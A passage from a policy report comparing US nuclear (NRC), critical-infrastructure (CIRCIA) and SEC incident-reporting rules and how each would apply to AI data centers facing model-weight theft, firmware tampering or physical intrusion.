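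However, a licensee under attack may call the local police or start its emergency response before it notifies the NRC, even if that makes the notification late, as long as it then calls the NRC as soon as possible. The police may be able to send armed officers within ten minutes, which the NRC can't do.

The NRC may then ask for an open phone line to the site. After an attack, the licensee sets up the line once it has made its other required notifications and taken any immediate steps to stabilize the plant, defend it or get help. Someone who knows the site's security, operations or emergency response must stay on the line. This lets the NRC follow events without pulling people away from the emergency in its first minutes.

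The rules also allow for broken equipment by letting a licensee report over any available telephone system. In an emergency, it may discuss Safeguards Information, the legal category for sensitive details of a site's defenses, on an ordinary line. Classified information normally needs a secure line, but if that line is down, perhaps because of the attack itself, the licensee must still call on time and leave out the classified details. An AI operator would need a similar fallback, because an intruder who controlled its network might be able to read its email or cut off its internet phones.

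If the licensee learns something significant after the first call, it must call again. A written report is due within 60 days of the first call, except for a few kinds of event, such as those that a licensee reports only because it contacted the police. The report must cover:

- when the event happened and when the licensee discovered it,
- the equipment or procedures involved,
- the root cause, including any human error,
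- whether similar events had happened before and whether earlier repairs had failed,
- what the licensee has fixed, and when it will finish the rest.

The report must be clear enough for a security professional who has never seen the site to understand. If the licensee later finds a mistake or important new facts, it must submit a complete revised report that marks the changes, so that readers need only the latest version.

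A licensee can also retract a report. For example, the police may decide that the man on the fence was drunk and meant no harm. The licensee then phones the operations center, identifies the report and explains the retraction. It no longer has to send a written report, but if it has already sent one, it must send a revised version that documents the retraction. Retraction makes short deadlines much easier to accept, since a company can call before it is certain and correct the record later.

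### Why the NRC dropped its single one-hour deadline

Until the 2023 rule, licensees had one hour to report any physical security event that required notification. The NRC concluded that this deadline might not reflect how serious an event was. An armed attack is more urgent than a failed sensor that nobody has exploited, yet both had the same deadline. The new rule required licensees to call about attacks sooner and gave them more time to report most other events.

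The rule also made some voluntary reporting compulsory. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC had asked licensees to report hostile acts and suspicious activity. Licensees differed in what suspicious activity they reported and how quickly they reported it. They were inconsistent even though they had a strong regulator, a small industry and a recent national disaster to motivate them. This is relevant to AI, where reporting is still mostly voluntary.

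The NRC first proposed revising the notification rules in 2006. It published a fuller proposal in 2011 and added to it in 2013 and 2015, but did not issue the final rule until March 2023. Part of the delay came from the rule's other main subject, whether guards could carry machine guns and other restricted weapons. The NRC estimated that the rule, including the weapons provisions, would cost the agency and the industry only about $3 million in total.

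The rule was harder to put into practice than its cost suggests. Companies were supposed to comply by January 8, 2024, but they asked for exemptions because they had trouble with some of the definitions and deadlines and with the calls to control towers. According to the NRC's *Part 73* (2024), a progress chart, the agency issued the last of three revised guides only on September 10 of that year. The exemptions were to expire within 300 days of that date, and special enforcement guidance stayed in effect for problems that only a further rule could solve. An authority that licensed AI facilities would benefit from testing its definitions with operators before the deadlines took effect.

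### What the 2026 proposal would change

In June 2026 the NRC proposed to loosen many of its security rules, including those on reporting. It was acting on Executive Order 14300, in which President Trump told the agency to rewrite its regulations and reduce unnecessary burdens. In the NRC's announcement, Chairman Ho Nieh said the existing rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past." The NRC expects the package, which also covers drug testing, guard training and other areas, to save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how it discounts future savings.

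The four deadlines for calls about physical events would stay, but the NRC would change much of what surrounds them:

- Licensees would no longer have to send a written report after a 15-minute or eight-hour call.
- They could change the order of their calls about suspicious activity when circumstances justified it.
- A guard's weapon that was out of its proper place, but not lost, would go into the log and no longer require a call.
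- Section 73.77 would lose its own deadlines, and licensees would report a harmful cyberattack as a safety event or a security event, depending on what it affected.

The NRC's argument for dropping the written reports is reasonable for a nuclear plant. After an attack, NRC staff would go to the site promptly and document what happened. After a minor failure, an inspector could follow up at the next routine visit. Both depend on the agency having enough inspectors who know the sites. A new AI licensing authority might have few inspectors in its first years, and would then need the written reports more.

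The proposed text would loosen the cyber reporting rules as well as merge them. At present, a licensee must call within an hour if a cyberattack damages a security function, and must send a written report within 60 days. Under the proposed text, it would have eight hours to call and would not have to write a report, unless the attack also fell into a category with a shorter deadline. The new section 73.77 would mention only attacks that did harm. The four-hour deadline would no longer apply to attacks that could have done harm but failed, or to suspected attacks by insiders. Some of these events might still count as tampering, as a newly discovered weakness or as suspicious activity, but the duty to report them would be less clear.

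The NRC's main reason is that licensees already use the other channels. This is a good reason to merge the channels, but a weaker one for allowing more time to report or for no longer requiring reports of failed attacks, which can reveal a weakness before anyone exploits it.

The NRC's security proposal did not appear to be final in early December 2026. The executive order gave the NRC 18 months, until November 23, to finish its new rules. In March, Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported that officials thought they were on schedule. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* had scheduled the security proposal for May 18, but it came out on June 26. Comments closed on July 27, and by September the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) showed a final rule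 on January 12, 2027. On October 28, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had finalized under the order. The existing deadlines for reporting security events therefore still seem to apply.

### How well the model fits an AI data center

The nuclear system works partly because it is small. The United States has fewer than 100 operating power reactors, and a single agency licenses them all. The largest AI data centers are also few, and even fewer companies run them, so one licensing authority could take reports from all of them on one phone line.

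The physical security rules would need the least adaptation. Data centers also have outer fences, restricted rooms, guards and cameras, and drones can watch or attack them too. An unauthorized person in a server hall is much like one in a reactor's protected area.

Much of the nuclear system depends on work the NRC does before anything goes wrong. The eight-hour category makes sense only because each licensee has a security plan that states how quickly it must cover a gap. Other categories refer to the site's strategy for defending particular equipment. Before an AI authority could adopt these deadlines, it would have to approve a plan for each facility that listed what the operator was protecting and how long each defense could be out of service.

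The comparison weakens when a thief takes information. If someone steals uranium, the licensee can find the loss by measuring what is left, and the police may be able to intercept it. The rules also require a call within an hour when a licensee recovers a lost shipment of the most dangerous material. Someone who copies model weights leaves the originals untouched, so an inventory would show nothing missing. A report made after the copying has finished can still warn other operators and help investigators, but it will rarely undo the theft. For AI, the most valuable reports may therefore be those about early signs, such as a stolen password or a disabled log.

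Remote intrusions cause a second problem because the reporting clock starts at discovery. Gunmen at a gate are obvious, so a 15-minute deadline means the NRC hears about them within minutes. A hacker may stay in a network for months before anyone notices, so an operator could meet the same deadline and still report a theft half a year after it happened. Short deadlines would therefore need to come with monitoring requirements.

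The order of calls would also have to change. Local police can respond to an armed attacker, but they can do little about a hacker working from abroad. It would make more sense for an AI operator to call the FBI or government cyber responders first about a network attack, and local police first about a physical one.

Attempted breaches are even harder to handle, because an AI authority could not require a report of every automated probe of a data center's network. The NRC can require a report each time someone tries to break into a nuclear plant because people seldom try. The test in the nuclear cyber rule, whether an attack could have harmed an important function, is a better model. The "credible prospect" test in Representative Moran's bill would filter attempted thefts in a similar way.

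Section 73.77 protects the operation of a plant rather than secrets as such. The hacker who read OpenAI's employee forum in 2023 disabled nothing, and neither would a thief who quietly copied a model, so both events could fall outside the rule if an AI authority adopted it word for word. The authority would have to list keeping the model weights secret as a protected function, alongside keeping the machines running and the doors locked.

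Nuclear rules on protecting secrets are probably better precedents for weight theft than the rules on stolen uranium. Plants that enrich uranium with restricted technology must report visitors who slip away from a tour or photograph sensitive equipment. The NRC imposed this duty because the technology could help other countries build nuclear weapons. The 2026 proposal would require licensees to report any actual or suspected loss or compromise of classified information by phone within one hour of discovering it, and in writing within 48 hours. This duty would apply even without evidence that anyone had misused the information. A commercial developer's weights are not normally classified, so the rule would not cover them, but a license could impose the same duty.

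## What would the US critical-infrastructure reporting rule require of a data center?

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) would require most large data-center companies to report serious cyberattacks to the federal government within 72 hours. The theft of a model's weights would probably count, whether or not it led to any injury. A failed attempt would not count, nor would an intruder walking through the server hall without touching anything. The requirement has not taken effect because the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has not yet issued the rule implementing the law.

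The government has not released the text of the final rule. The best guide to it is the proposed version, CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024). Any details below that are not in the law itself come from that proposal.

### What Congress fixed and what it left to CISA

Congress requires a company to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. CISA can't extend either deadline. Congress also limited the duty to companies in 16 critical-infrastructure sectors, such as energy, communications and information technology, and set a minimum level of harm below which CISA can't demand a report.

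The statute left CISA to decide which companies in critical-infrastructure sectors must report, whether to set the threshold for a reportable incident above the statutory minimum, and what a report must contain. CISA proposed a threshold very close to that minimum, so the final rule could make fewer incidents reportable than the proposal did, but hardly any additional ones.

The general federal definition of a cyber incident includes events that put a system in imminent danger. Congress left those events out of CIRCIA, which covers only events that actually jeopardize a system or the information on it. CISA acknowledged good policy reasons to require reports of potential harm, as some other agencies do, but concluded that CIRCIA does not allow it. A compute license that required reports of near misses would therefore need some other legal basis.

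The 24-hour rule for reporting ransom payments applies when an attacker demands money by disrupting a company's systems or threatening to, but, on CISA's reading, not when a thief demands money not to publish stolen files. A developer that paid a thief not to publish its model weights would therefore have to report the theft, if it was serious enough, but not the payment.

### Which companies would have to report

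A company in one of the 16 critical-infrastructure sectors would have to report if it exceeded the federal small-business limit for its industry, which is set by number of employees or annual revenue. A smaller company would have to report if it met a sector-specific criterion. None of these criteria mentions AI or data centers. Those for information technology cover, among others, companies that knowingly provide or support technology for the federal government and companies that maintain software with special control over other systems, such as privileged access to computing resources.

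Many critics want CISA to drop the size test. The table shows what that would mean for three kinds of company.

| Company | Under the 2024 proposal | Without the size test |
|---|---|---|
| A large cloud provider | Must report | Must report if it serves federal agencies, as the largest providers do |
| A colocation landlord, which rents out space, power and cooling for other companies' machines | Probably must report | Perhaps only if it has federal customers |
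| An AI developer that runs its own cluster | Must report, unless it is still a small business | Must report if it supplies federal agencies or maintains certain privileged software |

The hardest case is the landlord, which might argue that it is a property company and not part of the information technology sector. That probably wouldn't help, because belonging to any one sector is enough, and the commercial facilities sector includes about a million office buildings. CISA believes that the overwhelming majority of organizations belong to at least one sector. Its examples of those that generally don't include law firms, advertising firms and think tanks.

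An AI developer would most naturally belong to the information technology sector. CISA's examples of companies it could cover include one with sensitive intellectual property whose compromise could significantly harm national or economic security, which describes a frontier developer quite well. If the size test disappeared, a developer without government customers might still fall under the software criterion, for example because it sold a coding agent that runs with administrator rights. It isn't obvious whether the criterion would apply, because CISA wrote it before such agents were common.

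The size test does not include computing power. A new company could own billions of dollars' worth of accelerators and still have few employees and little revenue. The small-business rules generally count affiliated companies together, so subsidiaries of large firms should still have to report, but an independent start-up might be exempt for a time.

The reporting duty would apply to the whole company, because CISA does not treat a building or a computer system as an "entity". An operator would have to report a serious attack on its payroll system as well as one on its accelerators. A facility license would probably be narrower, since it would cover one site and the systems connected to it.

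### The test for a substantial incident

CISA would require a report of any "substantial cyber incident". An incident qualifies if it leads to at least one of these results:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, which means that someone without permission has seen, altered or blocked access to something important in the company's systems,
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of the company's operations,
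- a disruption of the company's ability to do business or deliver its services,
- unauthorized access to the company's systems, or to private information in them, through a breach at a cloud company or other outside provider, or through a compromised supply chain.

Any unauthorized access through a supplier is reportable, even if it is not substantial. If an intruder instead guesses an employee's password, the break-in is reportable only if the intruder then does something more serious. CISA explains the difference by pointing to the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers hid malware in updates to a widely used network product. Such an attack may do little harm to each customer and still threaten the whole country, and CISA can see how far it has spread only if customers report it.

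For other intrusions, whether a loss is substantial depends on the type and volume of the data, the effects, and how long they last. Persistent access by an outsider would normally qualify, and even brief access to the most powerful credentials might. Events that would not qualify include a public website going down for a few minutes, a blocked phishing email, a failed login, a routine network scan, and malware that antivirus software caught before it ran.

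The proposal also excludes three kinds of event. Congress required CISA to exclude threats of disruption made to extort money, and incidents that someone causes in good faith at the request of the system's owner, such as when a hired tester accidentally crashes a server. CISA added lawful government activity, such as a search under a warrant. The good-faith exclusion probably wouldn't have applied to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face because, although OpenAI was testing its own models, Hugging Face had not asked anyone to attack its systems.

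A company might have to report an incident before it knew the cause. It would have 72 hours to report from the time it reasonably believed that someone acting without authority might have caused a serious outage. This could be awkward in an AI data center, where hardware fails every day. The operator would not have to report ordinary failures, but it would need a way to spot suspicious ones early.

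### When the breach starts with a supplier

Only a company that suffers one of the four results itself would have to report. If thieves reached a tenant's files through a flaw in a cloud provider's service, the tenant would have to report, provided the rule covered that tenant. The provider would not have to report the tenant's loss, but it would have to report if its own systems had suffered a substantial loss or if the incident hurt so many customers that it disrupted the provider's business.

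The proposed rule would not require a data center to warn its tenants of a breach. If the rule had been in force this autumn and had covered Notion, the company's 72 hours to report would have started only when it heard of the breach at Fireworks, more than a week after the attackers got in.

*CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026), from the law firm Covington & Burling, advises companies to require prompt notification in their contracts with suppliers. A large developer can probably insist on this, but a small tenant may have to accept the operator's standard terms.

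### Copied model weights

A theft of weights that caused no outage would probably still be reportable as a substantial loss of confidentiality. CISA would typically expect a report of any "meaningful exfiltration of data". Its examples include someone deliberately copying sensitive data to a flash drive or an online storage account without permission, so the rule would cover an employee who took home a checkpoint as well as a foreign hacker. The theft alone would be enough to require a report, whereas under California's law the developer has to report only after the thief uses the model.

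Which company had to report would depend on how the thief got in:

- If the developer ran its own cluster, the developer would report.
- If the thief reached rented machines through the operator's management network, both companies would probably have to report. The operator's own systems would have lost confidentiality, and the developer would have suffered access through a provider.
- If the thief used a password stolen from one of the developer's engineers, the operator's systems might have worked exactly as they should. Probably only the developer would have to report.

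The test does not depend on who the attacker is, so OpenAI's executives could not have relied in 2023 on their guess about the hacker's identity. They would have had to decide whether the loss of confidentiality was substantial. Exposure of details about an AI company's technology could well meet that standard.

A distillation attack would be much harder to fit into the rule, because the imitator only sends queries, as any customer might. This would probably not be a cyber incident, even if the imitation were nearly as good as the original.

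### Tampered accelerator firmware

An operator that found tampered firmware would have to report it only if the tampering had already led to unauthorized access or one of the other serious results. CISA counts microchips and their components as part of a computer system's supply chain and recognizes that new hardware may arrive already compromised, but a supply chain compromise does not by itself create a duty to report.

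If technicians found an implant in new accelerators before connecting them, the operator would probably not have to report it. If the accelerators were already running and the implant had given an outsider access, the operator would have to report it, even without evidence that any data had been taken. CISA gives the similar example of a company that automatically downloads a tampered software update, which opens its business systems to an intruder.

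The tampering might also happen inside the data center. A malicious tenant could alter the firmware of a rented accelerator to spy on the next customer. The operator would have to judge whether the loss of integrity was substantial, because this would not be a supply-chain attack on the operator. An implant on thousands of accelerators surely would be substantial, but one altered chip that staff removed the same day might not be. If the implant had reached the next customer's data, that customer would have to report the incident, however small the loss, because the access came through its provider.

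The exemption for implants found early is a serious weakness. A manufacturer or shipper that let one batch of chips be altered may have sent similar batches to other operators. A warning would help those operators most before they installed the chips. The nuclear cyber rule covers attacks that could have caused harm, but CISA can only invite companies to report an implant found early.

### A break-in with no network intrusion

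CIRCIA would not require a data center to report a stranger who entered the server hall and left without touching anything. An event is a cyber incident only if it jeopardizes information or a computer system, and this one would do neither. The European data-center rules and the nuclear rules would both require a report.

Theft could change the answer. Stealing a disk with readable model weights would cause a loss of confidentiality, and the definition does not require the thief to use a network. Stealing an accelerator that held no data would be an ordinary theft unless its loss disrupted the operator's services.

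It is less clear whether the rule covers physical sabotage. The proposed definition covers any occurrence that jeopardizes an information system without lawful authority, and it does not specify electronic means. Read literally, it could include cutting the power cables, or even a drone strike like those on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. CISA also quotes a technical definition of "disruption" that mentions damage to equipment and facilities. However, CISA's own examples of reportable incidents all involve attacks on computers or the theft of data, so an operator could reasonably conclude that the rule was not meant to cover physical sabotage. A license should settle the question by listing physical events separately.

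### What a company would have to send and keep

The first report would describe the affected systems and their locations, the dates, the weaknesses the attacker exploited, the defenses in place, the attacker's methods and the company's response. It would also include a copy of any malware the company had found. The company would have to provide only the details it had, so it could meet the deadline with a partial report.

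It would then have to send updates promptly whenever it learned something substantially new, until it told CISA that the incident was over and that it had "fully mitigated and resolved" the damage. The proposed text does not explain how this standard applies to a stolen file that nobody can retrieve, so a developer might never be able to declare a theft of weights fully resolved and could have to keep sending updates for years. The European code avoids this problem by defining "resolved" more loosely.

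The company would also have to keep its evidence for at least two years after its last required report. The evidence would include messages from the attacker, relevant logs, records of network traffic, copies of computer memory and any investigators' reports. The company wouldn't have to create records it didn't already have. Keeping memory copies could be a burden in an AI data center, because operators clear accelerators' memory between jobs and lose money while the machines sit idle. But putting an affected machine straight back to work might destroy the only trace of an implant.

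### What happens if a company does not report

CISA could not fine a company for reporting late. If it had reason, such as a news story, to believe that a company had failed to report an incident, it would send a request for information. If the reply was late or inadequate, CISA's director could issue a subpoena, but no sooner than 72 hours after the request. The company would then have seven days to appeal. If it still refused to comply, the Attorney General could ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena, and the court could punish further refusal as contempt.

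This process has more force than it seems to. Information that CISA obtains by subpoena lacks the legal protections given to reports, and CISA can share it with prosecutors and regulators, so a company has a good reason to answer the first request. CISA must also refer serious noncompliance to an official who can suspend or bar a company from federal contracts, and knowingly lying in a report is a crime.

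The threat of losing federal contracts would matter greatly to a large cloud provider. A developer with no government business would have little to fear from reporting late, as long as it answered CISA's first letter. Representative Moran's bill, by comparison, would allow a fine for each day of delay. CISA's process is also too slow to help during an attack, since nearly two weeks could pass before the agency got anything from an uncooperative company.

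### The estimates and the objections

CISA estimated in 2024 that the rule could affect 316,244 entities, which would file 210,525 reports between 2023 and 2033, or about two for every three entities. It put the total cost at $2.6 billion, of which the federal government would pay $1.2 billion and industry $1.4 billion, or about $4,400 per entity over the 11 years. Most of industry's cost would come from learning what the rule requires, followed by keeping records and then filing the reports. The delay since 2024 has made these dates obsolete, and a narrower final rule would lower the totals.

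CISA proposed to cover many companies because the law limits which incidents it can ask about, and it reasoned that it would otherwise receive too few reports to reveal trends. A licensing authority would have only a handful of operators, so it could ask each of them about many more kinds of event, including failed attacks.

Industry has mainly objected that the rule would cover too much. Some commenters wanted to limit it to companies that own critical infrastructure. CISA replied that Congress had chosen the wider phrase "an entity in a critical infrastructure sector". Others wanted to report only attacks on critical systems. CISA answered that an attack on a system that seems unimportant can still do serious harm, and that companies would otherwise have to decide in advance which of their systems were critical.

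CISA heard similar complaints at town halls in June 2026. According to Fein and colleagues, many speakers urged it to drop the size test, and several warned that the definition of an incident would flood the agency with reports of little value. CISA made no commitments but repeatedly asked for specific wording and objective criteria. When speakers complained about how much they would have to report within 72 hours, officials pointed out that companies could add details later.

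Some speakers also worried about collecting details of so many companies' network designs and unrepaired weaknesses in one place. CISA acknowledged the risk and seemed willing to consider asking for less information. The objection would be especially strong for AI data centers, because the collection would be very useful to a foreign government seeking model weights. A shorter first report would reduce the danger and be easier to file on time.

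The remaining complaint was duplication, since many companies already report to other agencies. CISA promised to coordinate with those agencies, and the proposal would let some companies file a similar report with another agency instead. In September the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

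### When the rule might take effect

CISA missed its October 2025 deadline to finish the rule, and a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security delayed it further, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. In a post that month, *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, the law firm Wiley Rein said it was unclear how far CISA had changed the proposal.

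The White House still listed the rule as pending on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), and the rule does not appear to have come out since. The review can take up to 90 days, until December 30. Until the rule takes effect, only civilian federal agencies have to report incidents to CISA. A private data center can report voluntarily through the same online form, which CISA expanded in November to ask whether an incident involved malware, hacking, social engineering or an insider.

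## What happens when a breach must be disclosed to investors?

CIRCIA reports would be confidential, but publicly traded companies in the United States must already disclose their most serious cyberattacks to the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates U.S. securities markets, requires a company to publish a notice within four business days of deciding that an attack is material, meaning important to investors. A theft of model weights would probably be material for a company that depends on one model, but perhaps not for a large company with many other businesses. A privately owned data-center company usually has no such duty.

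### What the company must publish

The company files a Form 8-K, the public notice that American companies use to announce important events between their regular financial reports. Item 1.05 of the form covers cyberattacks, and companies have had to use it since December 18, 2023. The SEC's final rule (2023) requires the company to describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and any material impact it has had or is reasonably likely to have, including on the company's finances.

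The company may leave out technical details of its systems, their weaknesses and its planned response if publishing them would make the response or repair harder. The SEC first proposed requiring more, including whether the attack was ongoing and whether anyone had stolen data, but dropped those items after critics warned that they would help attackers. It also did not adopt a suggestion that companies always disclose losses of intellectual property. A developer whose model weights were stolen would therefore have to disclose the theft only if it was a material part of the incident.

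The reporting deadline runs from the day the company decides that the incident is material, not the day it discovers the incident. If managers decide on a Thursday, the notice is due the following Wednesday. To prevent stalling, the SEC requires companies to decide "without unreasonable delay". A company would break this rule if it postponed a board committee's meeting on the question or rewrote its procedures to allow more time. When an attack reaches what a company considers its "crown jewels", the company may know enough to decide long before its investigation ends. It can file an incomplete notice, but must add each missing fact within four business days of learning it.

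### When a theft of weights is material

Under the Supreme Court's definition, information is material if a reasonable shareholder would be substantially likely to consider it important, or to think it significantly changed the "total mix" of information available. The SEC refused to set a dollar threshold because a theft can matter to investors before anyone can estimate its cost. Companies must also consider harm to their reputation, customer relationships and ability to compete, as well as the chance of lawsuits or regulatory action.

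The table applies this test to four invented thefts.

| Who lost the weights | Would the company have to tell investors? |
|---|---|
| A publicly traded developer that earns most of its income from one model | Probably, because a rival could now offer the same product |
| A publicly traded giant for which the model is a small part of the business | Perhaps not, unless the theft damaged its reputation or led to serious legal trouble |
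| A tenant of a publicly traded data-center operator | The operator would, if it was likely to lose important customers or face large claims |
| A privately owned developer | Usually not, however serious the theft |

The test is whether a breach matters to investors, not how much it endangers the public. Suppose thieves copy an older model that a large company has almost stopped selling. The model might still help them attack hospitals, but the theft would barely affect the company's profits.

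If thieves take the weights of a developer's best model, the developer might also struggle to name the impact, even if it feels sure the loss is important, because the thieves might use the model in secret for years. AT&T faced a similar problem after hackers took phone and text-message records of nearly all its customers. It filed under Item 1.05 in July 2024, although it had not yet decided whether the theft was likely to affect its finances materially. According to the law firm Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025), the SEC's staff rejected AT&T's view that an incident could be material without having any material impact to disclose. So the developer would probably have to point to the likely damage to its competitive position.

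### The companies outside the rule

Item 1.05 applies to companies that must file regular reports under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. These include Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which run many of the largest data centers. A start-up owned by its founders and a few venture funds is normally exempt, as is a data-center company owned by a private equity fund. Either could still be covered if it had sold bonds to the public or had a very large number of shareholders. OpenAI was privately owned in 2023, so it would not have had to tell investors about the theft from its employee forum even if the rule had already been in effect.

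Foreign companies listed on an American exchange have a lighter duty. They generally have to publish in the United States only what they disclose elsewhere about a material incident.

A public company that rents machines from a private operator may still have to disclose a breach at the operator. The SEC reasoned that investors would consider a serious loss of data important even if the data was on someone else's computers. But it generally does not expect the company to seek information from the operator beyond their usual channels, so the company and its investors might not learn of a breach if the operator said nothing.

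### How the Attorney General can delay disclosure

A company can postpone its notice if the Attorney General finds that publishing it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. Guidelines from the Department of Justice (2023) stress that the danger must come from the disclosure, not from the attack itself. They expect this to be rare, because a company can usually describe an incident in general terms. The main grounds are that:

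- the attackers used a method for which no well-known defense exists, and disclosure could lead to more attacks,
- the affected system contains information that the government considers sensitive, and disclosure would expose it to further attacks,
- disclosure would undermine repairs to critical infrastructure,
- disclosure would reveal a confidential source or spoil an operation against the attackers.

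A newly found flaw in a widely used accelerator could easily meet the first test if its maker had not yet fixed it. A simple theft of weights is less likely to meet it, because announcing the theft would not make the stolen copy any more dangerous.

The company first contacts the FBI, either directly or through another agency, and explains why disclosure would be dangerous. The FBI checks the facts, consults other agencies and sends its assessment to the Justice Department. If the department agrees, it notifies the SEC in writing. All this must happen within the same four business days, so the department advises companies to contact the FBI before they finish deciding whether the incident is material. According to the National Law Review, the FBI will not process a request unless it arrives immediately after the company determines that it must disclose.

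The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can grant a final extension of up to 60 days, but only for national security. Any delay beyond those 120 days needs an order from the SEC. A delay can cover just part of the disclosure, such as how the attackers got in. If the danger passes early, the company must file within four business days of the Attorney General's notice, as Mondaq explains.

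The government does not appear to have published a count of these delays. Ervine (2024), in *Cybersecurity*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that companies had received them "several times" in the rule's first six months. The newspaper's source was Matthew Olsen, then head of the Justice Department's national security division, who gave no number.

One later case is public, and it resembles a theft of weights. In August 2025, hackers breached F5, which makes equipment and software for managing network traffic, and stole source code for its BIG-IP products. F5 (2025) told investors on October 15 that the Justice Department had approved a delay on September 12. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2025) reported that internet scans had found more than 260,000 exposed F5 systems worldwide, and that the company's October security update listed 44 new flaws. The delay may have given F5 time to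 prepare fixes for those flaws, but customers who didn't know about the theft could not take precautions in the meantime.

F5 told investors that the theft had not materially affected its operations and that it was still assessing the effect on its finances. It later said that some customers might delay purchases while they sought reassurance, and its shares fell 7.8% the next day, according to Hagens Berman, a law firm that represents investors. The firm is investigating whether F5 decided that the breach was material earlier than its notice implied. A developer whose weights were stolen might likewise see no disruption at first but lose customers' trust months later.

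### What companies have filed

Many companies filed before they knew whether an incident was material. Debevoise counted 26 companies that had filed under Item 1.05 by February 2025, and only seven reported a material impact in their first notice. Of the other 19 companies (73%), some had not yet decided whether there was a material impact, and others said there was none. Two of the 19 later amended their notices to add one.

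They also filed quickly. The median company published its notice 4.5 business days after detecting the attack, and nearly half did so within four, although the clock may not have started by then. Companies may have filed early because they feared that the SEC would accuse them of delay, or because most of these attacks disrupted business in ways customers would have noticed anyway. Weight theft has no such visible effect, so an AI company would probably disclose it more slowly than these figures suggest.

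In May 2024 a senior SEC official, Erik Gerding, asked companies to put voluntary notices under Item 8.01, which is for other events, so that investors would not mistake minor incidents for major ones. He wanted companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had found material, even if they did not yet know the full impact. Debevoise found that 17 companies used Item 1.05 before the statement and nine in the rest of 2024, while the number using Item 8.01 for cyberattacks rose from six to 28. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found a similar split over a slightly different period, with 26 companies using Item 8.01 and 15 using Item 1.05.

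A newer dataset from edgar.tools, a company that sells financial data, contains 71 Item 1.05 filings up to mid-2026. The number is small for a country with thousands of public companies. It could mean that few attacks are material, or that companies use a high threshold for calling an attack material.

### How share prices react

Share prices tend to fall a little after these notices, mainly at small companies. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) compared share prices the day before and five trading days after 54 filings by 36 companies, and found an average fall of 3.07%. Companies worth less than $2 billion lost 7.49% on average, while larger ones gained 0.43%. Technology companies did no worse than others. The edgar.tools data show a median fall of 2.4% and declines after 41 of 61 filings.

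These numbers are rough. Block did not subtract overall market movements, so some of the falls may have had nothing to do with the attacks. He counted repeat filings by the same company as separate incidents, but many may have been updates, since half the companies in Debevoise's count had amended their notices. He also seems to have sorted companies by their value when he collected the data, not when they were attacked. A company whose shares had collapsed was therefore more likely to count as small, which would exaggerate the difference between small and large companies.

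Even so, the results give little reason to expect the largest data-center operators' share prices to fall much after a breach. Amazon or Microsoft could lose a tenant's model in a breach without investors reacting much, unless the loss threatened the rest of the cloud business.

### The campaign to withdraw the rule

Attackers have tried to use the disclosure rule to put pressure on their victims. In November 2023 the ransomware group AlphV complained to the SEC that MeridianLink, which sells software to lenders, had not disclosed a breach that AlphV itself had carried out. The complaint was premature because companies did not have to comply with Item 1.05 until the following month, but the tactic would work better now that the rule applies.

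Five banking and securities groups cited the case in SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking on the Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance, and Incident* (2025), which asked the SEC to withdraw Item 1.05. They argued that public notices undercut confidential reports to the government, that the procedure for delaying disclosure is too narrow and complicated, and that companies are confused about which item to use. They also warned that insurers and plaintiffs' lawyers can exploit early statements, and that fear of disclosure discourages staff from writing candidly about an attack. They said the older rules protect investors well enough by requiring companies to disclose attacks when general principles call for it.

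The same groups renewed the request in April 2026. In SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), they said that Item 1.05 filings about cyberattacks had more than halved in 2025, while those under Item 8.01 had climbed to about 50 since the SEC's guidance. They took this as a sign that the mandatory item is unnecessary. That doesn't follow, because the SEC had told companies to move immaterial incidents to Item 8.01. Filing under Item 8.01 is also voluntary, and a company would be most tempted not to file after an embarrassing theft that nobody else had noticed.

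The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee supported the SEC's proposal to make incident disclosure mandatory, and also wanted companies to explain how they had judged materiality. Supporters said that companies were disclosing too little, and one expected the rule to leave insiders less time to trade on the news. The SEC agreed that disclosure had been inconsistent, and added that if companies could wait for their next quarterly report, investors might learn of one attack within weeks and of a similar one only after months. On the worry about sharing warnings, it said that a company may alert the government and similar companies at once, and that doing so does not by itself mean the company has found the incident material.

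The critics' strongest objection is that a company may have to announce an attack before it has driven the attackers out. The SEC accepted that risk in order to inform investors. The risk could be greater for an AI facility, because an intruder who learned from the news that the operator had noticed him might rush to copy whatever he had not yet taken.

Item 1.05 still appears to be in force as of December 2026. The SEC is reviewing its disclosure rules, and two of its commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, voted against Item 1.05 in 2023. In November the SEC (2026) proposed changes to the disclosure rules for executive and director pay, but it does not seem to have proposed withdrawing Item 1.05.

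### The SolarWinds case

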